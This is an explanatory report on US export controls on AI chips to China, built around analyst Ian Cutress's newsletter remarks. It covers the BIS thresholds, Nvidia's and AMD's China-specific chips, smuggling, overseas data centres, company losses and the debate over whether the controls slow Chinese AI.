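# Ian Cutress on US export controls on AI chips and their effects on China

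## Ian Cutress and the chip rules he comments on

Ian Cutress is an independent semiconductor analyst who writes and makes videos about processors, AI chips and the companies that sell them. He earned a doctorate in computational chemistry at Oxford in 2011, using early Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) to study chemical reactions before GPUs became the standard hardware for AI. He then analysed processor designs and covered the industry's research conferences for AnandTech, an engineering-focused technology site. In 2022 he left to found More Than Moore, an analyst firm with a newsletter of the same name. He also runs the YouTube channel TechTechPotato and co-hosts *The AI Hardware Show*.

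More Than Moore sells advice to the industry that Cutress covers. According to his speaker biography for RAISE Summit, an AI conference, its clients include Intel, AMD, IBM and Qualcomm, and he also consults for institutional investors. Some of these clients have a direct interest in US export controls, the government rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad without a licence. AMD, for example, needs a licence to sell its MI308 chip in China. The firm has also made content for the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, the server maker Supermicro and the Chinese internet company Baidu, so it has commercial ties to companies on both sides of the restrictions. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips in China in 2025, does not appear among the clients. These ties are relevant when Cutress writes about what the rules cost AMD, though they don't prove a slant in anything he has written.

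### His statements on export controls

Cutress comments on the industry in the newsletter, in his videos, on podcasts and social media, and in remarks to the press. Searches of the web and the news for his name and for the titles of newsletter issues found one statement by him on the controls. On 6 August 2025, Smith and Cutress (2025) summed up AMD's quarter in the subtitle of *AMD 2025 Q2 Financials* as "Revenues up, but MI308 headwinds hit hard". He may have made other statements in videos, podcasts and social media posts, which are harder to search.

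The subtitle is a judgement about one company's results. AMD made the MI308 for China, cut down to stay under the US limits, and the US government then demanded a licence for it anyway. "Headwinds" presumably refers to the Chinese sales that AMD lost or had to put off. The phrase doesn't show which of the two men wrote it, whether either thinks the policy wise, or whether they expect it to slow Chinese AI. Ryan Smith, the co-author, is a former editor-in-chief of AnandTech, and he and Cutress share the newsletter with a third AnandTech veteran, Gavin Bonshor, according to Reletter's *More Than Moore*, an entry in a directory of newsletters. The same series covered later results from AMD, Nvidia and Arm, and those articles are the natural places to look for more, though the byline on each needs checking.

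### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The restrictions behind that subtitle date from 2022. In August of that year, US officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences for the A100 and H100, its two leading AI accelerators (chips that train and run AI models in data centres), according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). They wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire H100s and while China's own chipmaking was still weak. The next month, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, declared that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, places this remark at the start of its account.

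The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, then issued the public rule on 7 October 2022. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), a critique of the policy, describes the rule as the Biden administration's first controls on AI chips for China.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies chiefly on a measure that it now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

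TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers in each operation

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so one that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations or 500 trillion 16-bit operations scores 8,000 either way. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 5,280.

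Under the 2022 rule, BIS required a licence only for accelerators that reached both a score of 4,800 on this scale and a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Chip designers could easily avoid the requirement by slowing the links and keeping the full computing speed. Pocketmags' *Nvidia Swerves Chinese Sanctions* reported that Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, cutting their link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

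BIS answered on 17 October 2023 by dropping the bandwidth test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control. That caught the RTX 4090, which was about 10% over the line according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*. For data-centre chips with lower scores BIS added a measure called performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

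The formula counts only the area of silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the figure by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with older technology. The two versions of the rule set the following limits.

| Version | A chip comes under control if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
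| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The hardware journalist Jarred Walton explained at the time that the density limit stops supercomputer builders from making up the difference with large numbers of weaker chips. For example, a hypothetical accelerator with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres would have a density of 20. Its maker could divide the design into four chips of 200 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 4,000, and sell them side by side. Each chip would pass a test of TPP alone, but its density would still be 20, far above 5.92, so all four would need a licence. To keep a chip with a TPP of 4,000 out of both tiers, the maker would have to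 spread it over more than 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area of the largest chip that current lithography machines can print in one exposure.

A limit on single chips still does not cap the total computing power a buyer can assemble from many of them. Jon Peddie Research made this point about the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version of the gaming card that Nvidia produced for China: if each card is 12% slower, a data centre could presumably install 12% more cards. The density limit makes it more expensive to compensate this way with data-centre chips, since the buyer needs more silicon and more links for the same total, but does not rule it out. The 2023 package also left it possible to use a chip without owning it. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the package, described BIS as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service", a step the bureau completed only three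 years later.

### From thresholds to case-by-case decisions

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls from processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and determines how fast data reaches it. Chinese companies had to rely on their stockpiles, and in 2025 Beijing asked Washington to lift the restriction as part of a trade deal, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KVIA. In the December 2024 package, BIS also added 140 companies and other bodies in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign parties on the list. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* attributes the additions to the risk of diversion, in which goods pass through a permitted buyer to a forbidden one.

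The administration's last large measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system. It never took practical effect because BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule.

On 9 April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to sit just under the 2023 limits, would now need a licence for China. Asia Times described the step as one of Washington's countermeasures in the tariff dispute with Beijing. AMD's MI308 fell under the same requirement. After the two governments agreed in June to de-escalate, Nvidia announced on 15 July that Washington would let H20 sales resume. AMD was still waiting for a decision on its own application, as Wu noted that summer in *Nvidia in Chinese Market*. In August the government attached a 15% fee to H20 exports, which was discussed on ChinaTalk's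 podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*.

The newsletter issue by Smith and Cutress reviewed April to June 2025, a quarter that fell almost entirely within the months when AMD needed a licence to ship the MI308 to China and did not have one. The "headwinds" they described therefore came from a decision about particular chips, which affected AMD even though it had kept to the published limits.

The next decision loosened the controls. On 13 January 2026 BIS formally opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, with a review of each application. Tang and Tran (2026) followed this change for the Institute for Security and Technology in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, one of the two chips that officials set out to keep from China in 2022, and more than three times the TPP at which a chip comes under control. But by late November 2026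 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some licences, and Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*.

### The rule of November 2026

The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. Since 2022 Chinese companies have increasingly rented computing power from data centres in other countries, a practice the earlier rules largely did not restrict. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule to restrict it, which took effect three days later. The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American semiconductors "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

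According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule sets two separate requirements for exporters. One depends on who uses the data centre. An exporter needs a licence to ship chips to any country if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS counts data centres that share their work over a network as one, so operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over several sites. The requirement also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

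The second requirement depends on where the chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS regards these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the rule as quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they submit monthly reports. There is also an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

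In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the checks that chip manufacturers and packaging firms must make on their customers. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre accelerators, and there are now fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer lacks BIS approval. The rules for manufacturers affect TSMC, for which Cutress's firm has produced content.

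BIS declared that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule is "interim final", meaning that it came into force before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to obtain licences. Morrison Foerster's lawyers advise industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, and they call some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Congress may go further. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect more legislation and name two bills, RASA and MATCH, in *No Red Flags*, an analysis of 4 December for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

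## Chips made for China and other ways round the rules

Cutress and Smith name one chip made for China, AMD's MI308, in their August 2025 subtitle. Two earlier subtitles in the newsletter refer to the controls without naming a chip. Their 6 May 2025 review of AMD's first quarter was subtitled "Solid Momentum and Outlook, Despite New Export Rules", and their 28 May review of Nvidia's results "China Headwind, Networking Tailwind". The headwind was presumably the new licence requirement for Nvidia's H20. The May subtitle on AMD is more positive than the August one, probably because it covers a quarter that ended before AMD needed a licence for the MI308.

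All three subtitles are about company results. Searches found no comment by Cutress on the A800, H800, H20, RTX 4090D or H200, how BIS measures chips, smuggling, or Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He has therefore touched on only one way round the rules, designing chips to fall just within the limits, and only on what happened to sales once the government stopped accepting such chips.

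### Designing to the limit

Nvidia's A100 only just reached the two 2022 limits. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia only had to slow the links to turn it into the A800, which it could export.

Nvidia did this without designing a new chip. Its chips contain spare circuits and tiny fuses so that the company can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Gregory Allen said in testimony to the House science committee that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links. US officials had assumed that a chip made specially for China would take several years to develop, as new chips usually do. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

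The slower links made little difference to buyers. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged that such chips performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. Link speed matters most when many chips train one model together and must exchange results. Even then, engineers can schedule much of the exchange to happen while the chips are still calculating. Intel adapted its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China in a similar way, according to *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* (Tom's Hardware).

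In October 2023, BIS dropped the bandwidth test and added a limit on performance density. Rhodium Group read the change as a warning to chip designers not to "even bother" developing a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would catch up. Patel and colleagues thought that Nvidia could not build another such chip, and that the density limit would force the company back to something like its V100 of 2017.

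Nvidia built the H20 anyway. It is an H100 with much of its computing circuitry switched off. The disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area under the formula, since Nvidia makes them with the same modern transistors as the rest, and this lowers the density. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 814 square millimetres of silicon:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

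Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The same calculation for the H100, which performs about 1,979 trillion operations on the same area, is:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Under the 2023 rule, a chip with the H20's density needed a licence if its TPP was 2,400 or more. The H20's TPP was 1.3% below that threshold. Its density was about 9% below 3.2, the level at which a data-centre chip with the same TPP would also have needed a licence.

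Published comparisons of these chips often mishandle sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. Chip makers often quote a speed with sparsity, which is twice the ordinary speed, but BIS uses the ordinary one. The common claim that the H200 is 13 times as fast as the H20 divides the H200's speed with sparsity, about 3,958 trillion operations a second, by the H20's speed without it. Without sparsity on either chip, the ratio is 6.7, consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimate of "over six times". Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* makes the opposite mistake. It halves an H100 speed that already excluded sparsity and arrives at a TPP of 7,912, half the true value. Published speeds also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as BIS does, so they need no further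 doubling.

Nvidia took the same approach for gamers with the RTX 4090D. Its TPP of about 4,650 is just under 4,800, the only limit that applies to graphics cards not meant for data centres. Unlike the A800, the card was not permanently held to its reduced speed. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) notes that owners could overclock it back to the level of the RTX 4090.

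### Why the H20 is weak at training and strong at inference

BIS did not limit memory bandwidth in 2023, and it had just stopped limiting link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and links just as fast. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
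|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth matters so much for inference, the running of a finished model, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and serves a single user, the H20 can read those 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second. The H100's limit is about 48. Each token takes only about 140 billion operations, and even the H20 can compute fast enough for some 2,100 tokens a second, so most of its computing power is idle while the parameters are read from memory.

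In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so computing speed limits how fast training runs. The H100 computes up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which makes training on H20s expensive, though still possible. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, an open model released in November 2024, on H20s.

The H20's advantage in inference also has limits. A chip that answers many users at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so computing speed matters more. In the example above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. This simple calculation leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip has to read separately for every user, so long conversations favour the H20 again. Twenty former national security officials and experts wrote to the Commerce Department in 2025 that the H20 outperformed even the H100 at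 inference, The Decoder reported. They were right about some workloads, but the H100 is faster for a busy service with short conversations or for the initial reading of a long document. Nvidia rejected the letter's criticism.

The gap in the rules mattered more as AI developers came to rely on inference to improve their models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that BIS had written the controls assuming that progress came mainly from training on ever more computing power, and that they were far less effective against inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, warned in 2025 that Nvidia was about to ship more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In total, 1.3 million H20s have the TPP of about 194,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.55 million.

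### From special chips to licences

As Rhodium Group had predicted, the rules caught up about eighteen months after the 2023 package, when the licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20, the MI308 and "their equivalents" (Fortune, 2025). A month later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, ruled out another chip based on Hopper, the design behind the H100 and H20. "It's not possible to modify Hopper any more," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

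Memory later became a constraint too. To comply with US controls, Nvidia cut the memory of its RTX 5090 D v2 gaming card for China from 32 to 24 gigabytes, according to the graphics analyst Jon Peddie. But in May 2026 Chinese customs officials barred imports of the card without giving Nvidia advance notice.

Nvidia also proposed the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell design with about half the power of the B300. The chip would have far exceeded the 2023 limits, so Nvidia needed the government's consent, which President Trump declined to give. His administration moved to allow exports of the H200 instead. Under the January 2026 conditions described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, BIS grants a licence only if the chip is readily available in the United States, and it caps shipments to China relative to US volumes. A chip sold only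 in China cannot meet the first condition, so for data-centre chips powerful enough to need one of these licences, BIS has in effect closed the route that Nvidia took with the A800 and H20.

### Smuggling

A Chinese company that wants a faster chip than US rules permit can try to buy it through intermediaries. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and then sends them on. Nobody keeps complete records of this trade, and the available estimates use different units.

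Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, according to TBPN Digest (2025). This is weak evidence because the digest is a secondhand summary of an interview. Tom's Hardware reported that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months of 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or more than 130,000 a year at that pace.

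In the largest recent estimate, from December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis put the power draw of the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.1 million chips if all were H100s. Newer chips draw more power, so the actual number may well be lower. Even half a million would be far more than the estimates for 2024 and 2025, so either smuggling has grown quickly or those estimates missed much of it.

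Estimates of how many chips a Chinese company has can include chips sold legally, so they don't measure smuggling. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. That total includes H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China at various times, so it does not show how many restricted chips DeepSeek obtained, if any.

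Nvidia has played down the problem. In May 2025 Huang said that the countries and companies buying its chips know diversion is forbidden and want to remain customers. "And so they monitor themselves very carefully," Fortune quoted him as saying. This reasoning applies to large cloud companies that want a long-term supply of Nvidia chips, but it is weak for a small intermediary set up to resell one shipment. When Huang spoke, Singapore was already investigating whether shipments of Nvidia chips had violated US restrictions. He was not responding to the SemiAnalysis estimate, which came a year and a half later.

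CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but says their success depends on two things, one of which is preventing large-scale smuggling. It describes this as exceedingly difficult and predicts that export controls will at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. If the 1.5-gigawatt figure is even roughly right, the United States has not prevented large-scale smuggling.

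### Data centres outside China

Renting chips abroad is simpler. A Chinese company opens an account with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its data and programs over the internet and receives the results. No chip enters China, and the customer can use the fastest chips on the market instead of settling for an H20 or paying a smuggler's markup. However, the customer depends on a foreign operator, which needs American chips and may have to drop its Chinese customers if the US government demands it.

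US officials knew early on that Chinese companies could get round the chip limits by using foreign cloud services. In October 2023, days after tightening the limits, the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, acknowledged that the bureau still had work to do on this, and he was unsure whether or how it could control such use (Taipei Times, 2023). By January 2025 data centres were multiplying in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected the AI Diffusion Rule to leave some of Malaysia's capacity stranded, but BIS never enforced the rule. Remote access was still the "path of least resistance" in February 2026, according to Tang and Tran.

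The November 2026 rule makes the route much narrower. Its threshold, about 760 H100s, equals only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so the number of chips a data centre can use to serve Chinese customers falls as chips improve. A Chinese company could still rent capacity at several unconnected sites, each below the threshold, in countries where BIS does not require a licence for every shipment. That would suit inference, because any site can answer any request. It would be little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and BIS counts networked sites as one.

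## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI, and what they cost US firms

Cutress has commented on what the controls cost US firms. On whether they slow Chinese AI, searches found no statement by him.

Cutress's assessment of the cost became harsher between the May subtitles and that of 6 August 2025, in which he and Smith judged that the MI308 headwinds had "hit hard". AMD (2025) had used the word "headwinds" a day earlier, when it announced that sales of its EPYC server processors were "more than offsetting headwinds impacting AMD Instinct MI308 shipments to China". Smith and Cutress added "hit hard", a gloomier reading than the company's.

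The subject then disappears from the subtitles. Reletter lists the subtitle of the newsletter's review of AMD's third quarter as "Rack'em, Stack'em, Roc'm", and the subtitle of its review of Nvidia's results that autumn is only a reminder about the company's unusual fiscal calendar. This is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because a subtitle has room for one theme and both companies had just reported record revenue.

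### What AMD and Nvidia lost

AMD's accounts support the description "hit hard" for the quarter Smith and Cutress were reviewing. The company took a charge of about $800 million, mostly for MI308 chips and parts it could no longer sell, on revenue of $7.7 billion. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 43% and would have been about 54% without the charge. AMD made an operating loss of $134 million but would have made a profit without the charge.

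The damage was smaller over a longer period. In November AMD (2025) reported record third-quarter revenue of $9.2 billion, with no MI308 sales to China. In the fourth quarter it sold about $390 million of MI308s there and reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, nearly half of what it had written off, according to its full-year results.

Nvidia's charge was larger than AMD's in dollars but roughly the same as a share of revenue. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments, about 10% of its $44.1 billion revenue, and still made an operating profit of more than $21 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It had expected to write off $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials (Fortune, 2025). Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune that customers outside China probably had no interest in the H20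 because "everyone would choose something better". He was mostly right, although Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that summer.

Nvidia also lost sales, but adding these to the charge would count some of the loss twice. Nvidia would otherwise have sold many of the chips it wrote off, so their cost is already part of the missing revenue. It could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the April quarter, and it warned that the restrictions would lower the next quarter's revenue by $8 billion. Revenue for that next quarter was $46.7 billion. If the $8 billion estimate was right, the rules removed about 15% of the revenue Nvidia would otherwise have reported.

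### Washington's part in the losses, and Beijing's

The US licence requirement explains nearly all of these losses up to July 2025. Washington then began to allow H20 sales again, and Beijing became the main obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated in August that the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political issues were settled. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that Chinese regulators barred the country's largest technology companies in September from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, another China-specific chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter. S&P Global (2025) noted that the Chinese government had objected to the H20 on security grounds.

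| Nvidia's quarter ending | Sales of China-approved AI chips | Company revenue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s sold before the licence rule, $2.5 billion not shipped | $44.1 billion | Washington, from 9 April |
| July 2025 | No H20s sold to China; expected loss of $8 billion | $46.7 billion | Washington |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s, against a possible $2–5 billion | $57.0 billion | Beijing |
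| July 2026 | H200s worth less than $0.9 billion | $89 billion from data centres alone | Beijing, and US conditions |

The last row comes from the results Nvidia published in August 2026, in which H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. Washington capped those sales at half the number of chips sold to American customers and required an outside laboratory to test the chips, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted H200s, but Chinese officials suspected that the United States was trying to profit from old technology and make China dependent on it again.

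Jensen Huang's best-known figure for the damage is that Nvidia "went from 95% market share to 0%" in China. He blamed American policy when he gave that figure in October 2025, as quoted by Fortune (2025), but by then Washington had agreed to H20 sales and Beijing was blocking them. Huang still had a point about Nvidia's better chips, which Washington did not allow him to offer. Some of Beijing's resistance may also be a reaction to the controls, because a buyer that has lost its supply once has good reason to look for another, though nobody can say how much Beijing would have resisted without them. Tang and Tran found in February 2026 that the offer of H200s did not appear to be altering China's drive to make its own chips, which suggests that Beijing's policy no longer depends much on what Washington permits.

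China's share of Nvidia's revenue was shrinking well before the H20 ban. It was more than a fifth in 2022 (Chen, 2023, *The AI Lockout*) and 13% in the year to January 2025. Sales to China roughly tripled over about the same period, to some $17 billion, but the share fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. That growth also helps explain how Nvidia could lose most of its Chinese business and still report record results.

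### The cases for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that China has nearly everything it needs for advanced AI except enough good chips. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, acknowledged in Senate testimony that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to spend. But he expected computing power to decide the competition, because more of it lets developers train larger models, and he credited the controls with much of China's growing lag in chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress take a similar position. If they are right, every accelerator sold to China eases its most important shortage, and maintaining that shortage justifies some lost revenue.

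Critics think China will develop advanced AI anyway and that the controls mainly determine whose chips it uses. In May 2025 Huang argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthens them abroad, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy cutting off AI chip*. The reasoning is that a new accelerator costs billions to design, and customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips pay for Huawei's next design instead. Those customers' engineers also find faults in Huawei's chips and write software for them, which makes the chips easier to export. Nvidia loses the income and the developers. ITIF accepts that Washington should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

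The two sides therefore disagree about whether chips are the constraint on Chinese AI, how fast Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, and whether lost sales weaken American research.

### Whether chips hold Chinese AI back

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power in training. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned and cited the supply of AI chips. By late 2026, both Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays. These later warnings are harder to attribute to export controls, because memory had become scarce and expensive worldwide for largely unrelated reasons.

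Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. It has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take Horinger about three and a half years. The size of the largest site matters a great deal for training, but this comparison doesn't measure the two countries' total capacity, and it leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

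Critics can point out that the best Chinese open models are only some months behind the American leaders despite this shortage. This is partly due to better algorithms and partly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation requires far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a company with few chips can follow closely even if it could not lead.

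American companies and officials are now trying to restrict distillation too. In late November 2026, CNBC reported that this effort and tighter access to Nvidia chips could together widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, relayed the forecast in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, where analysts also conceded that frontier training faces challenges. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to chips.

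The two sides disagree partly because they judge the controls by different standards. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is almost certainly true, but most supporters claim only that the controls slow China down. The evidence from DeepSeek and Horinger supports that claim for training, but is less informative about inference.

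### How fast Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Huawei says its current generation of chips, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That would be a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200 and more than three times that of the H20. In *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei*, Cao quotes a broker's report which found that the H200 outperformed every Chinese AI chip then on the market. Nvidia's newer chips are several times as fast as the H200.

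The two versions of the Ascend 950 differ in their memory. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, at 4 terabytes per second. With the 70-billion-parameter model used above to compare the H20 and H100, a single user could get at most about 23 tokens a second on the 950PR and 57 on either the 950DT or the H20. If the 950DT performs as specified and Huawei can make enough of them, Chinese companies will have little technical reason to want H20s, apart from Nvidia's more mature software.

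DeepSeek has begun to remove the software obstacle for inference. The company says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it has released the code it uses to run the model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Other Chinese companies can now adapt this code instead of writing their own from scratch. This supports the critics' prediction that developers who lose access to Nvidia will make its rivals' chips easier to use. But the code is for running a finished model, and its release does not show that DeepSeek could train its next large model on Huawei's chips.

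China can compensate for slower chips by using more of them, as it has plenty of electricity. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take about 450,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and more if connecting so many chips reduces their performance. Supply is therefore as important as design. Many of the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in Huawei's earlier 910C reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC, which is China's leading chip manufacturer but weaker than TSMC. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres.

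Smaller dies help because a single defect can ruin a whole die. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the share of good dies is:

Yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Suppose a factory leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. About 26% of the larger dies would work, and 45% of the smaller ones. Ignoring waste at the edge, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller. It would therefore yield about 28 good large dies or 79 good small ones. Each accelerator needs two dies, so Huawei would get about 40 accelerators from a wafer instead of 14, although each new accelerator has less silicon for computing.

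Estimates of Huawei's total output differ sharply. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In the baseline scenario, Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make enough processor dies for a large domestic market. SemiAnalysis identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Without it, Huawei cannot turn a good die into a competitive accelerator, so the US restriction on memory sales may now slow Huawei more than the limits on processors do.

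McGuire measured output in computing power and was much more pessimistic about Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still rise while these percentages fell, if Nvidia's rose faster. His estimate fits what Epoch AI found at Horinger, where Huawei had far fewer chips to install than Nvidia's customers do and the chips used more energy for the same work.

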